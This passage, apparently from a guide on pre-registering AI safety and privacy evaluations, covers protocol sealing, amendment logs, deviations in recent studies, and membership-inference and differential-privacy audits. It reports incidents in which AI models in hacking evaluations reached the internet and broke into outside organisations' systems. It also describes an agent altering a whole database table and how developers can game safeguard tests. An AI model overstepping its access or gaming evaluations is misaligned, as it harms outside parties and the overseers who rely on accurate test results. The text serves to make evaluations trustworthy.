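More cryptography of the same kind doesn't help, because every revealed item is authentic. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that a set of receipts still passes its own checks after some are removed, so readers need a figure from outside the set to notice that any are missing. For a pre-registered evaluation, that figure is the number of protocols the developer registered.

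Registering a claim with PRML does not commit anyone to publishing it either. The PyPI page for *falsify-inspect*, an adapter for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, states this and treats publication as a matter of conduct. PRML's specification suggests numbering each producer's claims in sequence, so that if a developer reveals claim 17, readers can ask what happened to the other 16. But a developer could register under a second name and start again from 1.

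### What counters selective disclosure

A registry can list every entry, including sealed ones, with the evaluator's name, the system under test and the date. A reader who finds 32 sealed protocols for one safeguard, all from the same day, will know not to trust the one the developer opened. Rekor also lists every entry, but a developer can use a new key for each, and nobody could connect them. A useful registry therefore has to check who is registering. It should also record which developer's system each entry concerns, because otherwise a developer could hire several contractors to register one protocol each under their own names.

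Someone also has to check the registry, because even a complete one may deter very little if nobody has that job. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a tutorial on verifiable logs, has designers write down who relies on each claim, who verifies it and who settles disputes. In its example, a phone company logs its software updates, its security team checks the log for duplicate version numbers, and an outside security company looks for malware. For safety evaluations, a regulator or a research group could search the registry for duplicate protocols and for entries without results.

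Those who rely on an evaluation can require registration before accepting its result, as medical journals did for drug trials. They should also set requirements for the protocol's content. Imamura points out that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a certificate from one audit doesn't rule out failures in others. He recommends that those who rely on audits specify the configuration they require.

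This would stop the developer from choosing among 32 protocols, since only one would be the right one. But the developer could still run the prescribed test 32 times and submit the best result, which is a real danger when the outcome varies by chance. The customer or regulator should therefore issue a registration number before each test and accept only the result filed under that number. To prevent the developer from requesting another number after a bad result, any later report should include the earlier ones.

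The fourth measure is a duty to report every outcome. Each registered protocol has a deadline by which the evaluator must file a result or explain why there isn't one, and the registry marks overdue entries. In the example, the developer could still register 32 protocols, but it would have to report all 32 verdicts, so readers would see how many were failures. Without a deadline, a developer could describe a failed evaluation as "still in progress" for years.

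A duty to report is hard to enforce unless someone can see which protocols exist, and a complete list of protocols is of little use if evaluators can register anonymously. Even together, a reporting duty, a complete list and named registration cover only registered evaluations, so a developer can still test in private first. The best defence is probably to let an outside evaluator choose new requests for the official test.

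### Publishing the protocol or sealing it

Full publication is the simplest way to expose duplicate protocols. It also lets critics object while the evaluator can still change the plan. They might notice that the threshold is too lax, or that the fine-tuning attackers have too few training examples to be realistic. With a sealed protocol, critics can raise these problems only after the test, when the developer has a verdict to defend. Publication also removes the risk that the evaluator will lose the nonce or break a promise to reveal the protocol.

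The main argument against publication is that developers can train against attacks they have seen. If an outside evaluator posted its 200 requests a month before the test, the fine-tuning attackers' success rate might fall from 19% to 1% on those requests and barely change on others.

An outside evaluator can claim that sealing the attacks from the public makes the test fairer, as long as the developer has no access to the sealed files. A developer that evaluates its own safeguard can't make this claim, because it already knows the attacks and can train against them. It may still have good reasons to keep dangerous material private.

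Evaluators can publish part of the protocol and seal the rest. In the running example, an outside evaluator could publish the four adversary classes, their budgets, the scoring rule and the decision rule, and seal only the requests, the attack prompts and the fine-tuning data. Knowing that each attacker will have 500 queries doesn't help the developer much unless it also knows what the queries are. The public part should give the number of sealed files and the purpose of each, so that the evaluator cannot quietly add or drop one.

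Carro and colleagues' protocol lets the evaluator choose public or private registration. The evaluator may share a private plan with a review board or another secure third party. Sharing it provides some of the benefit of outside criticism without showing the attacks to the developer, but the public then has to rely on the board's judgement.

If an evaluator seals part of a protocol, it should set a release date in advance that doesn't depend on the result. A promise to publish "when appropriate" would let it release the plans for tests that went well and keep the rest sealed. A registry that releases files automatically, as OSF does when an embargo ends, is safer than one that requires the author to act. For files too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can name an examiner who will receive them on that date. The evaluator should also deposit the files and nonces with a third party before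 the test, so that it can't prevent their release if the result is embarrassing.

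## Disclosed deviations and amendments

A timestamped protocol shows what the evaluator planned, but few tests go exactly to plan. Attack software may crash, the developer's service may go down, or a scoring rule may miss obvious cases. Under the third commitment, the evaluator can respond to such problems as long as it discloses every change.

An evaluator that decides in advance to deviate from its protocol can make an amendment, a dated change that leaves the earlier version on record. Suppose the protocol gives automated search 500 queries per attempt. An evaluator that decides on 600 and writes this down before continuing has made an amendment, but one that runs 600 by mistake and notices a week later can only report a deviation. In both cases, readers should be able to compare the test with the original plan.

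### What the evaluator knew at the time

The same repair can be harmless or suspect, depending on what the evaluator knew when making it. Suppose the protocol in the running example uses a judge model to score replies, and the judge marks every reply in French as a refusal.

If the evaluator finds a flaw in the judge on practice replies, before the test starts, it can simply fix it. The fix may raise or lower the attack success rate, but nobody knows which, so nobody can make it to get a preferred result.

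The evaluator might instead discover the fault after collecting all 800 replies but before anyone has seen a score. Repairing it then is still fairly safe, but people may not be fully blind to the outcomes. For example, an engineer who has never seen the totals may have read enough of the fine-tuning attackers' replies to guess that the safeguard is failing.

Once the developer knows that the judge counted 54 successes and that the safeguard failed, it has a reason to look only for errors that made the count too high. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 20 harmless replies and missed 20 real successes. These errors cancel out, so the true count is also 54. If the developer rechecks only the 54 recorded successes, it will find the 20 false alarms and report 34 successes in 800 attempts, or 4.25%, which is below a pooled threshold of 5%. All 20 corrections are right, but the new figure is less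 accurate than the old one because it still omits the 20 missed successes.

To avoid this, the evaluator should apply the repair to every reply, including those the judge scored as refusals, and give the work to people who don't know the totals. Some bias remains even then, because nobody would have rechecked the replies if the safeguard had passed.

### What an amendment log should contain

The table shows an invented log entry for the running example. The evaluator fills in the last field once the results are in.

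| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Second day of testing, 14:10, with an independent timestamp |
| Old text | "Repeat a crashed run once. If it crashes again, count it as a success." |
| New text | The same, plus "If the developer's service is down, wait until it is back before repeating the run." |
| Reason | An outage crashed 12 automated-search runs and their repeats |
| Who knew what | One engineer had seen the error log; nobody had read the replies or seen the totals |
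| Runs affected | 12 of the 200 automated-search attempts |
| Verdict both ways | Old rule: 20 successes, so automated search fails. New rule: 8 successes, so it is inconclusive. The safeguard fails either way because of the fine-tuning attackers |

The last field is the most useful to readers because it shows whether the change mattered. Here the change helped the developer with one adversary class, but the safeguard still failed. A critic could object that the developer, which runs the service, could cause an outage whenever attacks were succeeding. The developer could reply with evidence that the outage also affected its ordinary customers.

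Outsiders will find it hardest to check who had seen which results before an amendment was made. A system that records each time someone opens the results file would help. The evaluator should also timestamp each entry in the amendment log when writing it, so that nobody can backdate an amendment to make it look "blind" to the results. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should add a correction and leave the original in place.

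### Repairs to faulty test software

In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) examined the repairs they had made to three of their own simulated experiments. In each experiment, a language model proposed rules for scheduling production, paying workers or assigning tasks, and a program checked whether the rules met certain requirements. They froze numbered success criteria and thresholds before collecting data, and kept an append-only changelog in which each entry had to state how the change affected data they had already collected.

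Each experiment needed one repair.

| Experiment | Main fault | Repair | Data collected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production scheduling | The software crashed when a test case had no workable schedule | Draw a new case, as the protocol already required | 37 pairs of cases, all kept |
| Worker payments | The budget was 50, but any acceptable scheme had to pay out at least 60 | Raise the budget to 100 | None |
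| Task assignment | Scoring one rule altered the data used to score the next | Score each rule on a fresh copy | None |

Chen and colleagues classify repairs by the type of fault and by whether any data existed. The scheduling fault was environmental, meaning the surrounding software broke. Such faults are easy to notice because the run stops. The payment fault was a feasibility fault because no scheme could have met the requirements. If the researchers had missed it, they might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes.

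The task-assignment fault made the software measure the wrong thing. It caused no crash or error message, but every rule received the same score. The researchers noticed this only in a short trial run. A full experiment with this fault would have produced complete, plausible-looking results that were useless.

Only the scheduling repair came after data collection had begun, so the researchers had to show that the existing 37 pairs were unaffected. They checked that each pair had a workable schedule and published the check so that readers could run it. Similarly, a safety evaluator that fixes a crash in the fine-tuning software after 90 attempts could publish a script that confirms the fault occurred in none of the 90.

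The researchers' protocols forbid changing criteria, thresholds or scoring once data exist. They argue that if the measurements were wrong from the start, no check can show that the data are sound. They present this as a conjecture, because none of their three repairs tested it.

The ban seems slightly too strict for safety evaluations. An evaluator that has kept all 800 replies can rescore them all with a repaired judge. But it has to rerun attacks that never reached the system, like the 39 hidden instructions in Shaw's audit.

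Two of the repairs also changed the design of the experiment, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the new values by judgement. A budget of 65 would also have removed the contradiction. Such choices can determine the result of a safety test. If the fine-tuning software can't handle 1,000 training examples, cutting the number to 900 will probably give a similar result, but cutting it to 50 may turn a fail into a pass. The protocol could therefore require the smallest change that fixes the problem.

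The researchers had a rule to discard trial runs, so they could make early repairs without affecting the results. A developer could abuse the same rule by relabeling a bad first day of testing as a trial run. To prevent this, the protocol should fix the number of trial runs in advance and use separate requests for them.

### Deviations in recent studies

Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, trained 60 small systems, each with four linked modules, and tested whether a system generalises better when each module can read only its own part of a problem. The protocol required all 60 systems to finish training before the main test began, so that early results could not influence the rest of the study. The software instead tested each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 tests ran before the last system had finished training, and Marincat saw summaries of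 the results before the final analysis.

A consistency check then stopped the analysis because a planning file listed 1,224 cases for one diagnostic test, but the software had scored 2,448. The file's count was based on two sets of wordings, while the frozen plan specified four. Marincat corrected the number and started the final analysis 33 seconds later, and reports that the correction came before the verdict but was not blind to the outcomes.

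This correction is easy to accept, because the right number follows from the frozen plan and the wrong one had not affected any score. The broken embargo is more serious, because someone who sees early results can stop or repeat a disappointing run. Marincat reports that only logged equipment failures led to repeats and that the analysis included all 60 systems.

Such influence is also unlikely to explain the main result. The protocol required at least 11 of 12 matched pairs to show an accuracy advantage of at least 20 percentage points on both two-step and three-step problems. All 12 did, and the smallest advantages were 71 points on two-step problems and 39 points on three-step problems. But Marincat did not keep the records of some checks on the rented computers, so outsiders can't confirm that those checks took place.

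In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an AI agent that looks for security flaws. In half of the 20 runs, a second model checked the agent's findings before they went into the report. Moutesidis listed six departures from the registered design. The most important came after run 11, when both groups received a new instruction not to make changes that could affect more than one database record. In two earlier runs, one in each group, the agent had meant to change one record but changed a whole table.

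Stopping the test or leaving the agent unrestricted would have been worse. Moutesidis gave both groups the same instruction and reported the main result separately for the periods before and after the change. With the checking stage, the median number of findings flagged as false before the report was 2 in the first period and 5 in the second. Without the stage, the median was 0 in both periods. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the new instruction, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a smaller influence. A good log entry would also state whether anyone had looked at the first 11 counts when making the change, which Moutesidis does not mention.

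Another departure shows when it can be better to leave a fault unrepaired. Before run 4, Moutesidis found that the software did not fully mask login details in its records. Because the fault affected both groups equally and involved only test accounts, Moutesidis left it in place until the study ended, then removed the details before sharing any records.

The registered requirement for a follow-up study of 40 runs was that the full system keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. Moutesidis reported that the system had missed the requirement, although it would have passed if judged by the estimate instead of the bound.

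*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) had a more serious problem, because its scoring rule was wrong. The paper presents a system that decides whether a language model should trust a document or its own knowledge. The rule accepted any answer that contained the right name. Pham Van and Tran had also used it to train part of the system, which learned to favor long answers that listed several names. They calculated the system's score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When they introduced a stricter rule, that score fell from 48.9 to 19.2 on their own benchmark, while rival methods' scores moved by only a few points.

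By then, they had run one registered test on outside data with the lenient rule. Their system had beaten a simple method by 6.8 points on one dataset and trailed it by 1.2 on another. They stopped using either result as evidence. Setting results aside after seeing them is usually suspect, but here the researchers set aside a favourable result as well as an unfavourable one, and they still published both.

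Pham Van and Tran also published the failure of a second registered test. For the third, they wrote an amendment before reading any outputs. It added an improved version of the system but kept the registered one, with all its original measures. After seeing the scores, they found that the registered scorer kept only the first part of any answer written as a list. They corrected the scorer and published the scores from both versions. With one of the two language models they tested, the correction raised the simple method's score from −70.2 to −40.2 and barely changed their own system's score of −29.1, which cut their system's lead from about 41 points to 11.

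A correction made after seeing the outcomes is more believable when it weakens the researchers' own findings. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, which compared two ways of pairing AI models to write software tests, contains another example. An early analysis found that pairing models from different companies was far better (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). A review of the finished analysis then found that a limit on output length had silently cut off replies from the wordier model. After a fix and new runs, the difference was no longer significant.

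A developer whose correction turns a fail into a pass can't offer this kind of reassurance. The correction may still be right, but readers need stronger evidence for it, such as a new test.

### Faults found after publication

Some faults are discovered only after the evaluator has published a result. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that test environments they had thought isolated could reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The tests were hacking exercises built by the security company Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

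OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and that Irregular had paused the evaluations while it investigated. Meta's models had done the same, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the disclosed incidents to a single test scenario that several customers had used. The company put the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but, as The Record noted, did not give a total.

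These announcements were mainly about harm to outsiders and included no revised test scores. But open internet access could have raised a model's score by letting it find hints or tools online, or lowered it by letting it spend hours attacking the wrong company instead of solving the exercise.

The six runs that Anthropic identified in July make up about 0.004% of those it reviewed, too few to change an average score much. But to correct the scores, an evaluator needs to know how many runs had internet access, including those in which the model did no harm.

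An evaluator may need to revise its first correction. In September, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation, but after further experiments it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An evaluator should therefore keep its log open to new entries after publication and leave earlier explanations visible, so readers can see what it believed at each stage.

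A fault in one test is a reason to check others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a scan of recent internal evaluations. The scan found further misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

Evaluators can find the affected runs much more easily if they have kept good records. A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record for every run, with the version of the test software, the network settings, the permitted targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards. It also argues that evaluators should notify every customer whose tests used a faulty set-up, even if they discovered the fault while working for another customer. This advice would have applied to Irregular's shared scenario.

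Irregular now plans to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with customers in writing and to recheck its environments before each run. A registered protocol can include both steps. If it states "no internet access" and requires a connection test before the first counted attempt, evaluators should discover a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular before any model starts.

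Once the evaluator has listed the affected runs, it should mark the published result as under review, repeat those runs in a repaired environment, and publish the old and new verdicts together. If the model is no longer available, the evaluator can work out the worst case. Suppose novices succeeded in 2 of 200 attempts, the limit for a pass is 4, and the evaluator discovers that an extra safety filter was on during some of the failed attempts. If the filter affected two attempts, there could have been at most four successes without it, so the result is still a pass. If it affected three, there could have been five, and the result for that class becomes inconclusive.

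### When a deviation should void the verdict

A developer could use disclosure to excuse changing its pass criteria after seeing the results. If the pooled rate were 6.75%, it could raise the threshold from 5% to 7%, log the change with a plausible reason, and announce that the safeguard had passed. The log would be accurate, and readers who found the entry could discount the result, but many people would see only the announcement. Chen and colleagues argue that a study's credibility depends less on whether researchers make repairs than on whether others can audit them. That is reasonable for repairs that leave the criteria unchanged, but a threshold moved to suit the result isn't justified just because others can audit the change.

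A rule that voided a test after any deviation would cause different problems. Evaluators would have a reason to hide small mistakes, and might hesitate to stop an agent from damaging a database. It is better to decide in advance which changes can affect the verdict. The protocol in the running example could include the following rules:

| What happened | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The evaluator amended the protocol before collecting any data | The amended rule decides |
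| The evaluator repaired a fault while blind to the outcomes and treated all affected runs alike | The amended rule decides, and the report gives the original verdict beside it |
| The evaluator changed a threshold, scoring rule or treatment of runs after seeing the outcomes | The original rule decides, and the new result is exploratory |
| A fault made the original rule meaningless | There is no verdict until the evaluator repeats the test |
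| The developer saw the sealed requests or changed the safeguard during the test | Any pass is void |
| The evaluator hid a deviation that could have changed the verdict | Any pass is void |

Removing an adversary class after the results are in remains forbidden even if the evaluator discloses it.

Small deviations can together change a verdict. If one fault might have hidden two successes in a class and another might have hidden three, the evaluator should add all five to the recorded count before checking whether the class still passes. The report should put any deviation that affects the verdict next to the headline result, because few readers will look for it among dozens of minor log entries.

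A voided pass does not count as a fail. If the developer saw the sealed requests, the safeguard may still be excellent, but the test can't show that. A developer that fails because of a broken judge also has a fair complaint, and should get a new test with a repaired judge and new requests.

A developer might try to find a fault in every test it fails, because each retest gives it another chance to pass wrongly. The evaluator should therefore grant a retest only for a fault that could have caused the failure, ask someone with no stake in the result to confirm this, and publish both results.

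## Privacy evaluation: choosing the attacker and the measure

Anyone who reads a model's reply can judge whether it gives usable help with a dangerous request. Privacy attacks are harder to score, because some of the attacker's guesses are right by luck. An attacker who guesses that every patient in a city was in a hospital's training data will be right about every patient who was, but will not have learned which patients those are.

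A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models usually fit their training data better than new data. The attacker therefore gives the model a record, computes a score from the output, such as the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold. Some records are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them, and stronger attacks adjust for this. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), a common benchmark, the attacker trains many shadow models that imitate the target model, some with the record and some without, and then checks which group's scores the target model's score resembles more.

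### True and false positives

In another invented example, suppose a hospital trains a model on a random half of 2,000 patient records. An auditor attacks the model and flags 31 patients as members of the training data. Of these, 30 are members and one is a false alarm.

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, here 1 of 1,000, or 0.1%. The attack correctly classifies 30 members and 999 non-members, so its accuracy is 1,029 of 2,000, or 51.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

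Of the 31 patients the attack flagged, 30 were in the training data. If the hospital had trained the model only on patients with HIV, the attacker would now know those 30 people's diagnoses with near certainty. A hospital that reported only the accuracy could still say that the attack barely beats guessing, so researchers often report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

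That measure can also hide severe leakage, because it averages over everyone in the data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a "name-and-shame" defence, which reveals whether one person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet across the whole data set the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by only about one divided by the number of records. An evaluator could make the defence look as private as they liked by testing more people.

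Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and his co-authors used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found about 4% of members overall but found the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures were often mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land. A patient with a rare combination of illnesses may be exposed in the same way.

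Few evaluators can train 20,000 models. They can train far fewer by using canaries, which are records designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. With 500 randomly mislabelled pictures as canaries and only 64 models, Aerni and colleagues closely matched the result for the most exposed real picture. The 500 most exposed real pictures gave a true positive rate of only 63%.

They then retested five defences with canaries and attacks adapted to each one, and found that the usual tests had understated leakage by about a factor of ten. The right canary depends on the defence. One of the five trained the model mainly on unlabelled pictures, so the model was unlikely to memorise wrong labels, and mislabelled canaries would have made the defence look safer than it was.

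### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a training method. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can barely change the probability of any outcome. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small additional change in probability. The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can influence each training step and then adds random noise.

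The definition leads directly to a limit on attackers. Let D contain a particular patient's record and D′ lack it. Any attack on that patient is a rule that takes a trained model and answers "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of models for which the answer is "member". Then P(M(D) ∈ S) is the chance of a correct "member", the true positive rate, and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is the chance of a false alarm. Putting these into the definition gives

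true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The derivation makes no assumption about how the attack works, how much computing power it uses or what else the attacker knows. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true positive rate above 0.27%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is 298%, which rules out nothing because a rate can't exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but it still allows a true positive rate of up to 99.97%.

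### What one false alarm can prove

Suppose the hospital claims that its model satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Rearranging the limit gives ε ≥ ln(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate). The audit's rates give a lower bound of ln(3% ÷ 0.1%) = ln 30, or about 3.4. The claim allows a true positive rate of at most about 2.7 times the false positive rate, but the auditor found a rate 30 times as high.

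However, the estimate depends heavily on a single false alarm. If the true false positive rate is 0.1%, an auditor who tests 1,000 non-members will see no false alarms 37% of the time, one 37% of the time and two 18% of the time. Two false alarms would lower the estimate to ln 15, or 2.7, and none would make it infinite.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, set out how to get a bound that the auditor can trust. The auditor replaces each rate with a cautious limit:

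ε ≥ ln((lower limit on true positive rate − δ) ÷ upper limit on false positive rate).

Most auditors compute the limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly and so works for small counts. For 95% confidence overall, each limit may be wrong 2.5% of the time. For the hospital, the limits are 2.03% and 0.56%, so ε is at least ln 3.7, or about 1.3. The table compares this with variations.

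| Audit result | Estimate of ε | 95% lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 members found, 1 false alarm | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 of 1,000 members found, 3 false alarms | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 300 of 10,000 members found, 10 false alarms | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 30 of 1,000 members found, 1 false alarm, best of 20 thresholds | 3.4 | 0.6 |

The audit still contradicts the claim of ε = 1, but only narrowly. It would not contradict the claim with two more false alarms, or at 99% confidence, where the bound is about 0.9. An audit ten times as large with the same rates would contradict it clearly.

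These bounds also assume that the 2,000 guesses are independent, which would be true if the auditor trained a separate model for each one, but guesses about a single model are all affected by its quirks. Dorseuil and his co-authors describe "one-run" audits, which avoid training many models by using a different formula based on the number of correct guesses.

### Choosing the threshold or attack after seeing the scores

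A lower threshold for guessing "member" finds more members but raises more false alarms, and nobody knows beforehand which threshold will give the highest bound on ε. Many auditors try them all on the same scores and report the highest bound, and the last row of the table shows the effect. That bound is partly luck, just as one of twenty outcomes in a drug trial may look good by chance.

Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier audits that had done this. Without a correction, the bounds exceeded the true theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits found much less leakage than the guarantee permitted, so even an inflated bound rarely contradicted the guarantee.

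Choosing the strongest of several attacks on the same records overstates leakage for the same reason. Selecting results after the test makes the system look safer in the running example, but here it makes the system look worse, which benefits a competitor or a researcher who hopes to publish a violation. A hospital with a sound training method could be falsely accused, so it also has reason to want the auditor's plan registered before the test.

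The auditor can avoid the bias by fixing one attack and one threshold in advance. If it doesn't know which to choose, it can use half of the records to pick them and the other half to calculate the bound. It can also register a list of options and divide the permitted error among them, which lowers the bound from 1.3 to 0.6 for 20 thresholds. The correction lowers the bound less in a large audit. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, dividing the error among three attacks lowers the bound only from 2.7 to about 2.5.

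Evaluators should still use the best attack available, because a real attacker will. But they should measure its success on records they did not use to choose it.

### Different attacks find different people

A developer that runs its own evaluation is tempted to do the opposite and choose an attack that finds little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, show how easy this would be. On one image classifier, the Quantile MIA attack was 80.5% accurate and the RMIA attack 75.3%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA found 9.4% of members and Quantile MIA only 0.24%. A developer could run Quantile MIA, truthfully describe it as the more accurate attack, and report that it found almost no members at that false positive rate.

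The same benchmark sets the threshold in two ways. In "audit mode", the evaluator uses the true membership labels to find the best threshold. In "attack mode", the attacker has to estimate it from shadow models. On the same classifier, LiRA's accuracy fell from 74.2% in audit mode to 67.5% in attack mode, while Quantile MIA's stayed at 80.5%. The benchmark used only five shadow models, far fewer than LiRA normally uses, so these figures are weak evidence of how well LiRA performs with its usual number. A protocol should therefore state the number of shadow models.

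Even a well-chosen attack misses people that other attacks would find. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared seven attacks on five data sets. They ran each attack six times on the same target model, changing only the random seed. At a false positive rate of 10%, two runs of the same attack typically had in common less than 40% of the members that either had found. The exception was a simple attack with no randomness.

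The overlap between different attacks was even smaller, usually below 10% when Wang and colleagues counted only the members that all six runs of an attack had found. Combining four attacks with six runs each therefore found many more members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best single attack found 1.0% of members in one set of pictures, and the best combination found 5.6%. In a harder set, the figures were 4.2% and 28%. The researchers set the thresholds using the true labels, so an outside attacker might do less well.

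A single run of one attack could miss most of the people at risk, and a developer that runs the attack six times could report only the run that found the fewest. The protocol should therefore fix the attacks, the number of runs and how their results will be combined.

### How many candidates were members

The hospital's auditor tested equal numbers of members and non-members. A real attacker might have a list of patients of whom only 1% were in the training data. The prior, p, is this share of members among the people an attacker considers. It determines the precision, the share of flagged people who really are members:

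precision = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the hospital's audit, the precision is 97% with a prior of 50%, 77% with a prior of 10% and 23% with a prior of 1%. A developer can therefore describe the same attack as nearly always right or usually wrong.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They attacked models trained on four data sets, using 256 shadow models for each set-up. On one image data set, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This fell to 2.7% when the researchers trained the models with standard techniques against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely), and to 0.5% when they also started from a model already trained on other images. Neither change reduced the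 models' accuracy on new images.

They then aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. When they set the threshold on the target model itself, there were no false alarms, so the precision was 100% whatever the prior. An outside attacker can't do this, so they also set the threshold using only the shadow models, with these average results for the same pictures:

| How the target model was trained | Precision, prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
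|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The results varied widely between target models, especially in the bottom row. The flagged pictures also changed from run to run. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times with new random seeds, retraining both the target models and the attack. LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Ranking the pictures by how exposed they were gave a more stable list than applying a strict threshold.

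Wang and colleagues argue that a single attack understates the risk, while Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues argue that LiRA's positive results are less reliable than people thought. Both can be right. If a hospital promises that nobody can identify its patients, every patient whom even one run can confidently identify is evidence against that promise. But a positive result that disappears with a new random seed is weak evidence that the hospital used a particular patient's record.

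### Should unrealistic attackers count?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) would exclude most of these attacks from a privacy verdict. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, they propose five conditions that an attack must meet to be a genuine threat. They applied the conditions to 13 well-known attacks, in 61 pairs of attack and data set. Some pairs lacked the information needed to check a condition.

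| Condition | Requirement | Published tests that met it |
|---|---|---|
| C0: sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, confidential values are unique, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No data set covered its whole population |
| C1: no overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of 37 pairs |
| C2: competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of 50 pairs |
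| C3: reliable attack | Precision is at least 95% with a prior of 10%, with almost no false alarms | 16 of 61 pairs |
| C4: affordable attack | The attacker trains at most one extra model and uses modest resources | 5 of 13 attacks |

No pair met all of C1 to C4. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that defending against it may do more harm than good. Differential privacy makes models less accurate, and they point out that even a 1% drop in accuracy could have serious consequences in medicine, for example in diagnosing rare diseases.

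The harm to patients is a serious argument, but some of the conditions seem too strict. C0 rests on what the paper calls a paradox. If the data do not cover the whole population, a person can plausibly deny that a confidential detail is theirs, and if the data do cover everyone, membership is no secret. This argument is least convincing when membership is the secret, as in a data set of HIV patients, which the paper describes as sensitive.

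The 95% cut-off in C3 is debatable too. With a prior of 1%, a flag in the hospital's audit raises the chance that a patient was in the data to 23%. An insurer could find that useful even without certainty. With a true ε of 1, no attack's flag could have raised the chance above 2.7%. The paper accepts that uncertain results may give an attacker leads to investigate.

A hospital may still decide that unreliable attackers, or those who need a lot of compute, don't matter to it, but it must register that decision before seeing the results. In the audit, the attack's precision with a prior of 10% was 77%, so the attack fails C3. If the auditor used 64 shadow models, it fails C4 as well. After seeing 30 patients exposed, the hospital could cite either condition to dismiss the attack. If the attack had found nobody, the hospital could have claimed that its model withstood an attacker with 64 shadow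 models. Excluding the attack beforehand would be legitimate, as with any adversary class, but the hospital would then have to limit its claim to attackers who use less compute.

A single valid violation refutes a claim of ε = 1, whatever conditions were registered and however many resources the attack required, because differential privacy covers unrealistic attackers as well as realistic ones. An auditor testing such a claim should therefore give the attacker every advantage the definition allows, including access to the model's internals and the choice of the most exposed record.

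### Labelling what nobody tested

Evaluators also need a way to report attacks they did not run. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) presents software for testing language models split between a user's device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends their output to the server, and an attacker tries to reconstruct the user's text from that output. The software labels each relevant threat as covered, partial, unmeasured or out of scope, and it doesn't count an attack that crashes as one that failed.

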